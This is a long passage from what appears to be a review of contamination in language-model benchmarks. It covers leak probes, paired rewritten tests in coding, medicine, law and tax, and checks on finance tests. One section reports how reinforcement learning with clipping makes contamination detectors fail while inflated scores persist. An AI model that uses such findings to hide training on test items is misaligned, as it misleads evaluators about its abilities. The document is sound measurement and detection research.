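ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 91.21 on GSM8K, and the probe flagged 80.1% of the items as leaked. Counting every flagged item as wrong gives a floor score of 17.21, so exposure could account for up to 74 points. But the model's accuracy on the other 19.9% of items was 17.21 / 19.9, or about 86%. If it would have done equally well on the leaked items without seeing them, exposure inflated its score by only about five points.

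The two figures are far apart because they rest on different assumptions about the leaked items. The upper limit assumes that the model would have failed every one of them without exposure. This is very unlikely for a model that solves 86% of the unflagged ones, and the other three models scored between 72 and 85 on GSM8K with few leaked items. The five-point estimate assumes that the unflagged items are as hard as the leaked ones and free of exposure, and that training on the leaked items did not make the model better at the rest.

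The assumption that the model had not seen the unflagged items is especially doubtful here. A model that writes out a test file in order has probably seen the whole file, and the probe may have missed items because the model made small errors in reciting them. If so, the true inflation is more than five points. Training on some items can also raise accuracy on others from the same benchmark, as Chai and colleagues found for MMLU, which would also make the estimate too low. The estimate could instead be too high if the unflagged items are harder, which is possible because long questions are harder to recite exactly and may take more steps to solve.

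The same calculation gives different results for other tests of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base.

| Test | Leaked | Reported score | Floor score | Maximum inflation (points) | Clean-subset accuracy | Estimated inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.21 | 17.21 | 74.0 | 86.5% | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.60 | 14.20 | 84.4 | 97.3% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.15 | 32.81 | 26.3 | 50.2% | 9.0 |
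| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.94 | 80.57 | 6.4 | 86.5% | 0.4 |

The estimate is highest for GPQA-Main, although fewer of its items leaked than on GSM8K or OpenBookQA. Its questions are much harder, so memorisation can raise the score more. The three other models scored between 47.5 and 50.9 on GPQA-Main, so ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had no clear lead on the clean subset. On GSM8K, the clean subset has only about 263 questions, so chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about one to eight points.

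Recall also did not guarantee a correct answer on GSM8K. The model answered about 92% of the leaked items correctly, so it got roughly 80 questions wrong even though it had written out their text and final answers in other runs. The test prompts called for worked solutions, and the model may have made mistakes in the working instead of retrieving the answer.

### Training that hides the traces

Later training can remove the signals that many probes of a finished chatbot or reasoning model use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, using six mathematics and science benchmarks. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning problems, and another copy on the same problems plus half the questions from each benchmark, with solutions by a stronger model. The contaminated copy averaged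 47.2% and the clean one 38.4%.

The researchers applied ten detectors to the contaminated copy. The detectors scored the model's own answers, because an outsider would not have the solutions used in training. Five performed close to chance from the start. The table shows the four strongest, before and after brief reinforcement learning on clean problems. LiRA is a membership test that compares the model with a reference model, and Max-K% is like Min-K% but uses the most probable tokens.

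| Detector | AUC after contaminated fine-tuning | AUC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K% | 0.70 | 0.52 |

After a longer run of 156 steps, the loss, Min-K% and Max-K% tests were all close to guessing, but most of the score advantage remained. Wang and colleagues put it at 7.1 points over the clean copy before reinforcement learning. It was 5.0 points over a clean copy that had the same reinforcement learning, which is a fairer comparison.

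Extra training alone did not hide the contamination, which was still detectable after four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of detectability to *clipping*, a common rule in reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. In their analysis, clipping mostly removes the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions, so the probabilities for seen and unseen questions become more alike. The experiments support this explanation, as the AUC of the loss test fell by 0.14 with clipping but only 0.02 without it.

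In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models that could already reason well, using only benchmark questions and worked solutions. Average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points. Almost every detector performed close to chance, even though no further training followed, and LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. The models had become more confident on both the seen and unseen halves of each benchmark, so there was little difference to detect. The models may have learned a general way of solving such problems, as Olmo 3 seems to have done with the murder mysteries of MuSR. If so, part of the gain came from practice on the task rather than inflation.

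Some traces survive later training. Lau and colleagues tested their context probe on eight models that had been through fine-tuning or training on human preferences, and accuracy fell only for the two based on OLMo 7B, from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.86. However, they were looking for large collections of pretraining text, while Wang and colleagues were looking for a few hundred questions added during fine-tuning. None of the eight models had been through the kind of reinforcement learning that hid the signal. Access to base models helps because later training can make leaked items harder to find. Baidu published ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base as it was at the end of pretraining.

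### What the probes miss in a domain corpus

Researchers designed these probes mainly to find test items, which leave different traces from source documents. An annual report contains neither a benchmark's questions nor their published order. A developer could therefore train a finance model on every filing that a benchmark draws on, and both the order test and the continuation probe would still be negative.

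An evaluator could instead probe for the filings themselves, but each method has a weakness there. Annual reports reuse so much wording that a completion probe is useful only on passages that were new that year. Membership tests need similar filings that the model has not seen. The SEC's database makes filings public, so an outsider can safely call a filing unseen only if it was published after the model's training, which brings back the problem of dates. The context probe measures how closely a dataset resembles the training corpus, so a finance model could get a high contamination score even on the reports of companies that its corpus left out.

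One probe was developed with finance models in mind. Zhao, Li and Yang (2024), in *CAP*, set out to separate legitimate training on a benchmark's training questions from leakage of its test questions. They altered each question without changing the reasoning it required, for example by reordering the options or changing a year, and calculated

ratio = score on the original questions / consistency between answers to the original and altered questions

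A model that has seen the questions should score well on the originals but answer the altered versions less consistently, which raises the ratio. A higher ratio suggests legitimate fine-tuning if it appears on the training questions and leakage if it appears on the test questions.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on seven models and four finance benchmarks. Two finance models called FinMA had a higher ratio on the training questions of FinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports. FinMA's developers had disclosed that they used those questions. On FinEval, a Chinese finance exam, the general model Baichuan-13B and Disc-Fin, a finance model built on it, both had a higher ratio on the larger set of questions used for evaluation. This suggests that a finance model can inherit contamination from its base model. Zhao and colleagues also found that FinEval's validation set shared 21 questions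 with the test set of a general Chinese exam benchmark. But the differences in ratio on FinEval were only about 0.04, and the researchers report no error margins. A difference in difficulty between the two sets could produce a gap of that size.

Even proof that a filing was in a model's training text would not show that it raised the model's score. Singh's LeakScale measures the effect of exposure separately for this reason, and a single copy of MATH did not raise scores in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. A model might reproduce the opening of an annual report, which resembles thousands of others, but fail to give the revenue figure on page 60. Another model might give the correct figure because its training text included news coverage of the results but not the report itself. A probe for the filing would then correctly show no exposure, although the model could answer the benchmark's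 question from memory.

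## Rewritten and newly written tests in software, medicine and law

Some researchers compare scores instead of looking for traces of training text. They give a model the original test and a second version that needs the same skill but that the model cannot have seen. This *paired design* works on any model that answers questions, including closed ones. The second version may change the wording, numbers or answer options of the original questions, or consist of new questions.

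### What the difference between two scores measures

The difference between the two scores has several parts:

original score − new score = (*I* − *I′*) + *d*

Here *I* is the inflation on the original test and *I′* is the inflation that carries over to the new version. The last term, *d*, is the gap the same model would show without exposure, because one version is harder than the other. The difference equals *I* only if *I′* and *d* are both zero.

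Suppose a finance model scores 80% on published questions about annual reports and 70% on a rewritten version. A similar model that was not trained on the questions falls from 75% to 69%. About six points of the first model's ten-point drop are then probably due to harder questions, and the other four are an estimate of inflation. That estimate is too low if the rewritten questions are still close enough to the originals for memorisation to help.

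Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured both problems for 20 ways of updating a test, from replacing words with synonyms to generating new questions on the same subject. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks and fine-tuned each on the original test questions. For each way of updating a test, they calculated two measures:

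- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update.
- *Contamination resistance* is the share of updated questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

They compared individual questions because equal total scores can hide large changes. If a model answers only questions 1 and 2 correctly in one version and only questions 4 and 5 in the other, the two versions probably test different things.

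None of the 20 methods scored well on both measures, and none was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test across all five benchmarks. These results may be too pessimistic for leaks in pretraining, because Sun and colleagues contaminated their models by fine-tuning. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on leaked items carried over to reworded versions much more than exposure in pretraining did. Still, a model may benefit from memorising the original items if the rewrite is small, and a large rewrite may change the difficulty, so a paired study needs evidence on both points.

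### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems from 12 public code repositories. Each problem gives the model a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. The repositories are source documents in the sense used here because they contain the original programmers' fixes.

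OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two separate problems, flawed tests and contamination. To look for flawed tests, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required a particular detail, such as a function name, that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

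Flawed tests lower the scores of models that program well, while contamination raises scores, so the two effects can partly cancel out in a total score. Flawed problems also help detect contamination, because a model needs information from outside the problem to pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the software in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

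Marking all 31 problems wrong would lower GPT-5.2's score by 6.2 points. The total inflation could be higher, because exposure may also have helped with sound problems, or lower, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses. A programmer who uses Django might also know about `edit_only`, but that knowledge helps here only because the test gives the model code from before the parameter existed and grades its answer against the later code.

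OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for recall of the problems. GPT-5 received each problem's identifier, description, original fix and hidden tests, then had 15 turns to draw details out of the model being tested, changing its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

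All three models reproduced material from some problems. GPT-5.2 received part of a one-line description, about not querying a database when the username is missing, and wrote the exact repair, which also covered a missing password that the partial description did not mention. Gemini 3 Flash received a problem's identifier and gave details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in the astronomy package Astropy and quoted four lines of code with the comment above them.

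These examples are strong evidence of exposure, but not always to the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted old code that the repair deleted, which it could have learned from any earlier copy of Astropy without seeing SWE-bench or the repair. OpenAI did not publish a count of the problems each model could reproduce, or compare scores on those problems with scores on the rest. Its audit therefore supports dropping the test better than it supports any estimate of how much scores were inflated. That estimate would require a paired comparison, like the earlier one with altered coding tasks.

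OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probe found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Altered medical exams

Medical studies have often changed the answer options instead of the question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US licensing-exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions, which became the test set. The other 32 were left out. This kind of substitution can easily fail when a question asks for the best treatment, because removing the best option may make the second-best acceptable.

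All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. The test had few questions, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, but the models could have learned these patterns from text other than the test questions.

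The altered questions also require a different skill, because the model must reject every option that names a diagnosis or treatment, whereas it can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by finding the most plausible option. *None of the Others* (2025), an earlier study that made this change to general exams, reports relative drops in accuracy of 10% to 92.5%. It suggests that some models learned in pretraining that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which reports similar patterns in humans, found that average accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5%.

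A model's general preference for or against such an option can by itself change the result. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that models scored substantially lower when no listed answer was correct, except Med-Phi, which scored higher than on the original questions. Med-Phi improved in Polish but not in English, and the paper suggests that a bias from the model's mainly English training interfered with the evaluation.

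Exposure doesn't always predict a drop. A model that had memorised the original answer, say "reassurance", could choose "none of the other answers" because "reassurance" was missing from the options. Memory would produce the drop only if the model could recognise the right option but not recall it unprompted.

Response format can affect accuracy even when the question and options stay the same. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of the Spanish exam for specialist medical training, required models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option. On 108 questions, this lowered accuracy by four to five points for three models and by 15 points for Gemma-3-27B. Any earlier exposure to the questions was the same in both formats, so a drop of this size can come from the response format.

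In a larger study, *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) withheld the answer options from 2,576 questions in MedQA and two other medical exam benchmarks, and had a judge model mark the written answers. Average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They also showed each model only the options from the same questions and asked it to reconstruct each question. Individual models could reconstruct between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions.

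When shown the answer options, the models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. If the others are treated as a clean subset, a model that reconstructs 26.8% of the questions and has this average difference has a score inflated by about two points (0.268 × 7.4). As with other clean subsets, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the model may have seen questions it did not reconstruct. The questions that only the larger of a developer's two models answered correctly were less likely than average to be reconstructible by that model, which gives little support to a large effect.

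The two models with specialised medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, dropped the most when the answer options were removed, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. This would fit the earlier evidence that some medical models gained mainly from practice in answering questions. On MedBullets, one of the three benchmarks, however, two general models dropped the most. The MedGemma models were also only average at reconstructing questions, so unusually heavy exposure to the test questions is not an obvious explanation.

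Newly written questions avoid the problem of altered formats. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) compared 50 questions from a published exam-preparation book with 50 that the investigators wrote for the study. Both sets had four options, and senior geneticists reviewed the difficulty of the new questions. In February 2026, five models answered all 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models scored 98.4% on the published questions and 97.0% on the new ones, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of −1.3 to 4.1 points.

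The models made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers, so the comparison is insensitive to contamination. But scores this high also limit how much inflation is possible. If a model gets 97% of equally hard new questions right, having seen the published questions cannot explain much of its 98% score on them. These results provide little evidence about weaker models or harder questions, where exposure could raise scores more.

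### Case law and tax law

Legal tests often use text from court opinions, which are public and likely to be in many training corpora. CaseHOLD, for example, uses US opinions that cite an earlier case and summarise its *holding*, the point of law the court decided. The test removes the summary, and the model must choose it from five options.

In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) replaced the case names and citations in the 5,314 test passages with invented ones. GPT-4o's macro F1, a measure close to accuracy here, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin called the result reassuring but not conclusive.

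Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the experiment with ten newer and older models on 406 questions. Demir also showed the models the citation without the passage to see whether they knew the case. In a separate experiment, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these" to all 5,314. The table gives the results for five of the models, including pplx-decider, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

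| Model | Accuracy, original passage | Accuracy, invented names | Accuracy, citation only | Chose a holding when none was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 37.8% |
| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 67.7% | 41.1% | 65.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 50.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 34.7% | 85.6% |

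Guessing would score 20% when only the citation is given, so the strongest models' higher scores show that they knew many of the cases. Knowing case law is part of a lawyer's competence, but a model could use that knowledge here without understanding the passage. Replacing the names with invented ones, though, lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points across all ten models. GPT-4o-mini was the worst at noticing that the right holding was missing, although it knew the fewest cases from their citations and lost only 3.2 points with invented names. This supports the view that failing to choose "none" often reflects weak reasoning or a tendency to pick one of the holdings offered, rather than exposure.

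Replacing names with invented ones is a limited test of memory because it leaves most of the passage unchanged. Arvin's method altered roughly 10% of the text in a typical question, so a model could still recognise the rest, or the wording of the correct holding, from the published opinion. The experiment mainly shows that the models do not need the case name to answer. Demir accepts that it cannot show whether they saw the passages in training.

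Tests on tax law can be rewritten so that the answers change as well as the text. One such test, SARA, gives a model sections of tax law and a short description of a taxpayer. The model must either calculate the exact tax owed or judge whether a statement about the case is true. Because SARA also includes the law and the cases as computer programs, researchers can change the numbers and calculate the new answers automatically. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) did this for the cases, the rules or both.

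Nine models scored between 95% and 99% on the original true-or-false questions that involve calculation. Their scores fell to between 83% and 86% when the cases used new numbers. GPT-4o stayed at 80%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 80% to 82%. These two models were also among the worst at picking out the original SARA text from slightly reworded copies, a test meant to detect exposure. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the scores of leading models.

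However, the new questions may be harder. The false statements gave amounts within 1% to 5% of the correct tax, so a rough calculation would no longer rule them out. The exact-answer questions do not have this problem, and the same nine models lost an average of about seven points on them, compared with about 12 on the true-or-false questions. The seven-point drop could still reflect inflated original scores, but it is based on only about 100 cases, and the new numbers may also make the calculations harder.

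GPT-4o's steady score offers limited reassurance, because the model gave the exact tax in only 10% of cases. It is therefore very unlikely to have reached 80% on the true-or-false questions by calculating the tax. It may have used a shortcut that worked equally well on both versions.

There is less evidence on bar-exam questions. Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, including professional law, replacing key terms with indirect descriptions. Average accuracy across six models fell by 19.8 points in both law and moral scenarios, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

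Each subject had only about 17 questions, and indirect wording may make a legal question harder to understand. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy did not fall. The paper gives the average drop as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another.

Reddy M and Karmakar link the large drop in law to contamination, but their web search does not support this well. They searched for nine questions per subject and counted a question as contaminated if the results contained both its correct answer and much of its wording. They flagged four of the nine in professional accounting, five in anatomy and three in medical genetics. Professional law is not among the 15 most contaminated subjects they list.

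### Telling exposure from brittle reasoning

Small changes to a question can lead a model with brittle reasoning to a wrong answer, even if it has never seen the original. Memorisation can have the same effect, as it did in the MATH experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. If a closed model scores lower on rewritten questions, either or both could be the cause.

Altering new questions as well as published ones would help separate the effect of prior exposure from the effect of the alteration itself. If replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points on MedQA and by 26 on new questions of the same kind, most of the drop must come from the change, since the model cannot have seen the new questions. Exposure can explain only about four points. This comparison does not require a second model known to be uncontaminated, so outsiders can use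 it on closed models. Bedi and colleagues altered only MedQA questions, while Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues wrote new questions but did not alter either set in this way, so neither study's data allow this comparison.

Brittle reasoning is still a serious fault in a medical or legal tool. It means the original score overstates how well the model will handle unfamiliar cases. But removing leaked questions from the training text would not fix the brittleness, and the drop in score should not count as evidence that a developer trained on the test.

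### Private tests

Keeping a test private should prevent models from training on its questions, but it may not keep the test useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for *saturation*, the point at which the scores of the best models are too close together, near the highest level reached, to rank them reliably. They measured it with an index:

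saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The saturation index is 1 when the top five models have equal scores and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. Older tests tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

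Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. The index also depends on how one calculates the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests would not dominate. For a 400-question test with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 88%, this gives an index of 0.96, which they class as very high. Using the full number of questions gives 0.44, which is moderate. When they varied this setting, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but most benchmarks moved to a different class.

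More importantly, saturation does not show whether scores are inflated, because a private test can saturate when models learn to do the task, and a contaminated public test can remain unsaturated if only some models have seen it. The study is therefore not evidence that private tests are as inflated as public ones. It does suggest that developers can reach similar scores on a private test without access to its questions, perhaps by training models on the same kind of task.

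Private test questions can also leak into training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that this may happen indirectly, through collections of data from many sources, continued pretraining, or *distillation*, in which one model is trained on another's output. Replacing a test regularly would limit the damage, but good questions are expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 questions in the science test GPQA cost over $120,000, or about $270 each.

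In professional fields, keeping test questions private does not keep their source documents out of a model's training text. If an examiner writes a secret question about a 2021 annual report, the model may still have been trained on that report. To rule this out, the examiner would have to use documents that are either private or newer than the training text.

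## Tests on company reports

Most finance tests use public documents that were already old when developers trained today's models. Test makers choose company reports, write questions about them, and give the model either the relevant page or a way to search for it.

### How researchers write the questions

*FinQA* (2021) describes a test of calculations based on earnings reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019. The researchers kept pages with at most one table and dropped those with very long or complicated tables, which left 12,719 pages. Finance professionals wrote questions about individual pages and recorded the relevant passages, the formula and the answer. According to *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (2023), the finished test has 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages. *TAT-QA* (2021) covers questions that depend on a table and the paragraphs around it.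 It has 16,552 questions from 182 reports, or about 91 per report.

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) designed *FinanceBench* to be closer to an analyst's work, in which the model may have to find the right page in a long filing. They used 361 filings from 2015 to 2023 by 40 companies listed in the US. Financial analysts wrote or adapted about 2,250 of the 10,231 questions, and the other 7,983 came from templates. For these, two annotators copied standard figures from eight years of annual reports, and a program turned the figures into questions about, for example, Amazon's operating income in 2019 or PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation as a percentage of revenue.

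Anyone can download FinQA and TAT-QA, according to a comparison in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). Patronus AI offers a free sample of 150 questions from *FinanceBench* and licenses the full set.

### Why the reports are hard to keep out of training

A developer can remove FinQA's files from its training text fairly easily, but removing the reports behind them is much harder. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 finance tests, of which eight use SEC filings and four use annual reports whose sources it does not identify. A developer who downloads the SEC's EDGAR database therefore gets the source documents for most of these tests without looking at a question. Even a corpus without EDGAR would contain many of the same figures in press releases and news.

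Test makers also tend to choose companies that models are likely to know. FinQA uses S&P 500 companies, and Jiang and colleagues favoured companies with many years of annual reports. Another test in the *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* comparison takes all 100 of its questions from Apple's 2022 annual report. Shah and colleagues found that models recall the revenue of large companies best, so these choices make memorisation more likely.

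How much of the answer a report contains depends on the question. Islam and colleagues classified 8,908 of their questions and found that 28% required only extracting information, 66% required calculations or comparisons of numbers, and 6% required other reasoning. For a calculation, the report may contain only the inputs. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio, which is operating income divided by interest expense. For 2024 it is 32,972 / 257 = 128.3. A model that has memorised both inputs still has to know the formula and do the division, but it no longer has to find the right two rows in the filing.

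In the FinanceBench study, GPT-4-Turbo correctly answered 9% of 150 questions without documents and 85% with the relevant pages. The gap suggests that it relied on the pages. However, without documents it mostly declined to answer, and a model may decline even when it remembers the figure. Newer models may also remember more than GPT-4-Turbo.

### A test withheld until publication

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) reports unusually detailed contamination checks for Financial Touchstone, a finance test. The test has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from 22 countries, mostly for 2021 to 2023. Nearly every report has the same six questions, which cover revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial figures, business segments and the company's legal form.

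A search program splits each report into passages of 1,000 tokens and retrieves the five most similar to the question. All 20 models receive the same passages. A judge model compares each answer with a human-written reference answer. When the passages contained enough information, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 88.4%.

Spörer kept the questions, reference answers and collected reports off the public web until publication. Models were therefore unlikely to have trained on the reference answers, but they could have trained on the reports, which the companies had already published. The questions were not very secret either, because an earlier paper in 2025 had introduced the six prompts. Spörer later revised the wording, but anyone might write a question like "What was Nestlé's revenue in 2021?" The full dataset is now public, so later models may have trained on all of it.

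### Accuracy without the right passages

Spörer's main check compares questions for which the search found enough information with the 575 for which it did not. Across all models, accuracy was 77.9% in the first group and 12.0% in the second. Spörer argues that a model that had memorised the reference answers would depend much less on the retrieved passages. The correct answers in the second group need not come from memory, since an incomplete set of passages may still contain the main figure.

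This is good evidence against widespread recall of complete answers. It also allows a rough estimate of how much recall could inflate the score. Let *r* be the share of questions that a model can answer from memory, *a* its accuracy on the rest, and *s* its accuracy when the passages are sufficient. If memory is equally likely to help with easy and hard questions, then

*s* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

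inflation = *s* − *a* = *r* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.12 and *s* = 0.779, inflation is about three points. It is much smaller than *r* because the model could have answered most of the remembered questions by reading. If memory helped only with questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, inflation would be the full 12 points.

These estimates assume that a model uses memorised information when the retrieved passages are insufficient. But the task is to answer solely from those passages, so a model that follows the instructions may leave out a figure it has memorised. The two groups of questions may also differ, because a search is more likely to fail when the answer is spread over several pages, and such answers are harder to memorise. For questions about key financial figures, the judge passes an answer only if it includes at least 60% of the figures in the reference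 answer, including the most important ones. A model could therefore have memorised a company's revenue and still fail the question.

A better check would take the questions for which the search had succeeded, remove the passages, and tell the models to answer from memory. Answers to the same question could then be compared with and without the passages. Reporting results separately for each of the six questions would also help, because a single revenue figure is much easier to remember than a list of cash flows.

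Even a perfect comparison of a model's accuracy with and without the report passages would miss some effects of training on the reports. A model may recognise a figure it could not recall. It may also know how a particular company lays out its tables, and so choose the consolidated total over a similar figure for one division. Both advantages need the passages, so they would raise accuracy only when the passages are supplied. Knowing how annual reports are usually organised is a real skill, but knowing the layout of the tested reports will not help with a company the model has never read about.

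### Four models that did better

Accuracy without sufficient passages was 6.6% for Grok 4, 12% to 13% for the two Claude models, and between 20% and 29% for Kimi K2.6, ERNIE 5.1, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max. By the formula above, a recall rate of 29% would imply about eight points of inflation for a model that scores 80% with sufficient passages.

Spörer thinks these four were mainly better at using incomplete passages, but acknowledges that the effects of reasoning, leakage and the judge cannot be fully separated. The four have the latest knowledge cutoffs, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded them, while Claude Opus 4.6 graded the other 16. Spörer had other judges regrade 100 answers, and they agreed with the original grades on 89% to 94%. This supports the grading overall, but a random sample of 100 would include only about 19 questions with insufficient passages, too few to rule out a difference between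 judges on those. Having Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the four models' 2,300 answers to the 575 questions would show whether the change of judge affected their scores.

One of Spörer's case studies is a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The reference answer listed five areas of strategic growth, such as skin care and plant-based foods, although the passages also named the company's three formal reporting segments, which would be the more usual answer. Only GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max, both in the group of four, matched the reference answer. A model that had seen the reference answers would be more likely to make this unusual choice, but the five areas were also in the passages, and one question is very weak evidence. Collecting all the questions with unusual reference answers would give a much stronger test, similar to OpenAI's use of flawed programming problems.

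### Countries and report years

Spörer also reasoned that a model trained on more SEC filings than other models should do unusually well on American reports. The models ranked in broadly the same order on American and other reports. All of them did slightly better on the American ones, which Spörer attributes to those reports being easier.

The check can detect exposure only if exposure differs between models. If every developer had trained on EDGAR, all the models would do better on American reports and their ranking would not change, which is what Spörer found. The same pattern would appear if American reports were easier. Comparing large and small companies within each country would help distinguish the two explanations, because reports from one country follow similar rules but differ in how often other texts repeat their figures.

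Models can also differ on particular kinds of report even when their ranking is stable. GLM 5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 correctly gave the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 got it wrong. The report gives revenue in crores, an Indian unit of ten million. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may do better on some reports from outside the US because their training text covers more Asian financial documents.

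It is plausible that the Chinese models benefited from their training text, but the evidence is a single question. Twelve of the 20 models answered it correctly, and only eight of the 20 came from Chinese companies, so at least four others were also right. If the Chinese models did benefit, they may have learned to read crores, which would help with any Indian report, or they may have memorised this company's revenue. Testing the models on Indian reports published after their training could distinguish between these explanations.

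Comparing accuracy by report year is less informative. Spörer expected accuracy to fall for later years if older reports had leaked into training and newer ones had not. It rose instead, from 76.8% for 2021 to 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023. But most of the models came out in 2025 or 2026, when reports for all three years had long been public, so most models could have seen reports from every year in the comparison.

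Finally, Spörer points out that the reports contain about 83 million tokens, roughly 0.001% of a typical training corpus, and that the sample includes lesser-known companies. Models can still memorise text that makes up a small share of the corpus, as the repeated biographies in Wei and colleagues' experiments showed. The second point is stronger, because other texts may never mention the revenue of a small Thai manufacturer.

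### Questions on new filings

Using filings newer than the model is a more direct way to exclude source documents. For *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about 90 filings by 45 large US companies. The filings were each company's latest annual and quarterly reports as of November 15, 2026, and 89 dated from that year. The answers come from machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings. Each question comes with three pages in random order, and for 875 questions one of these pages contains the answer. The model has to give the figure, the page and an exact quote that contains the figure.

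Nandula tested ten small open-weight models. Their accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B scored highest. Eight date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot have trained on the 2026 filings. Qwen3.5-9B dates from February 2026 and Granite-4.2-8B from August. Granite could have trained on some of the annual reports, because companies publish most of them early in the year.

New filings also contain old facts, and 125 of the questions ask for figures from an earlier period in the main financial statements. One question elsewhere in the test asks about Bank of America's derivatives in the first nine months of 2025, figures the bank had already reported that year. Models could have memorised such figures, but their average accuracy in the main statements was about 67% for earlier periods and 79% for the current one. Memory gave no visible advantage, but a small one could be hidden because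 choosing the right column is probably harder for an earlier period.

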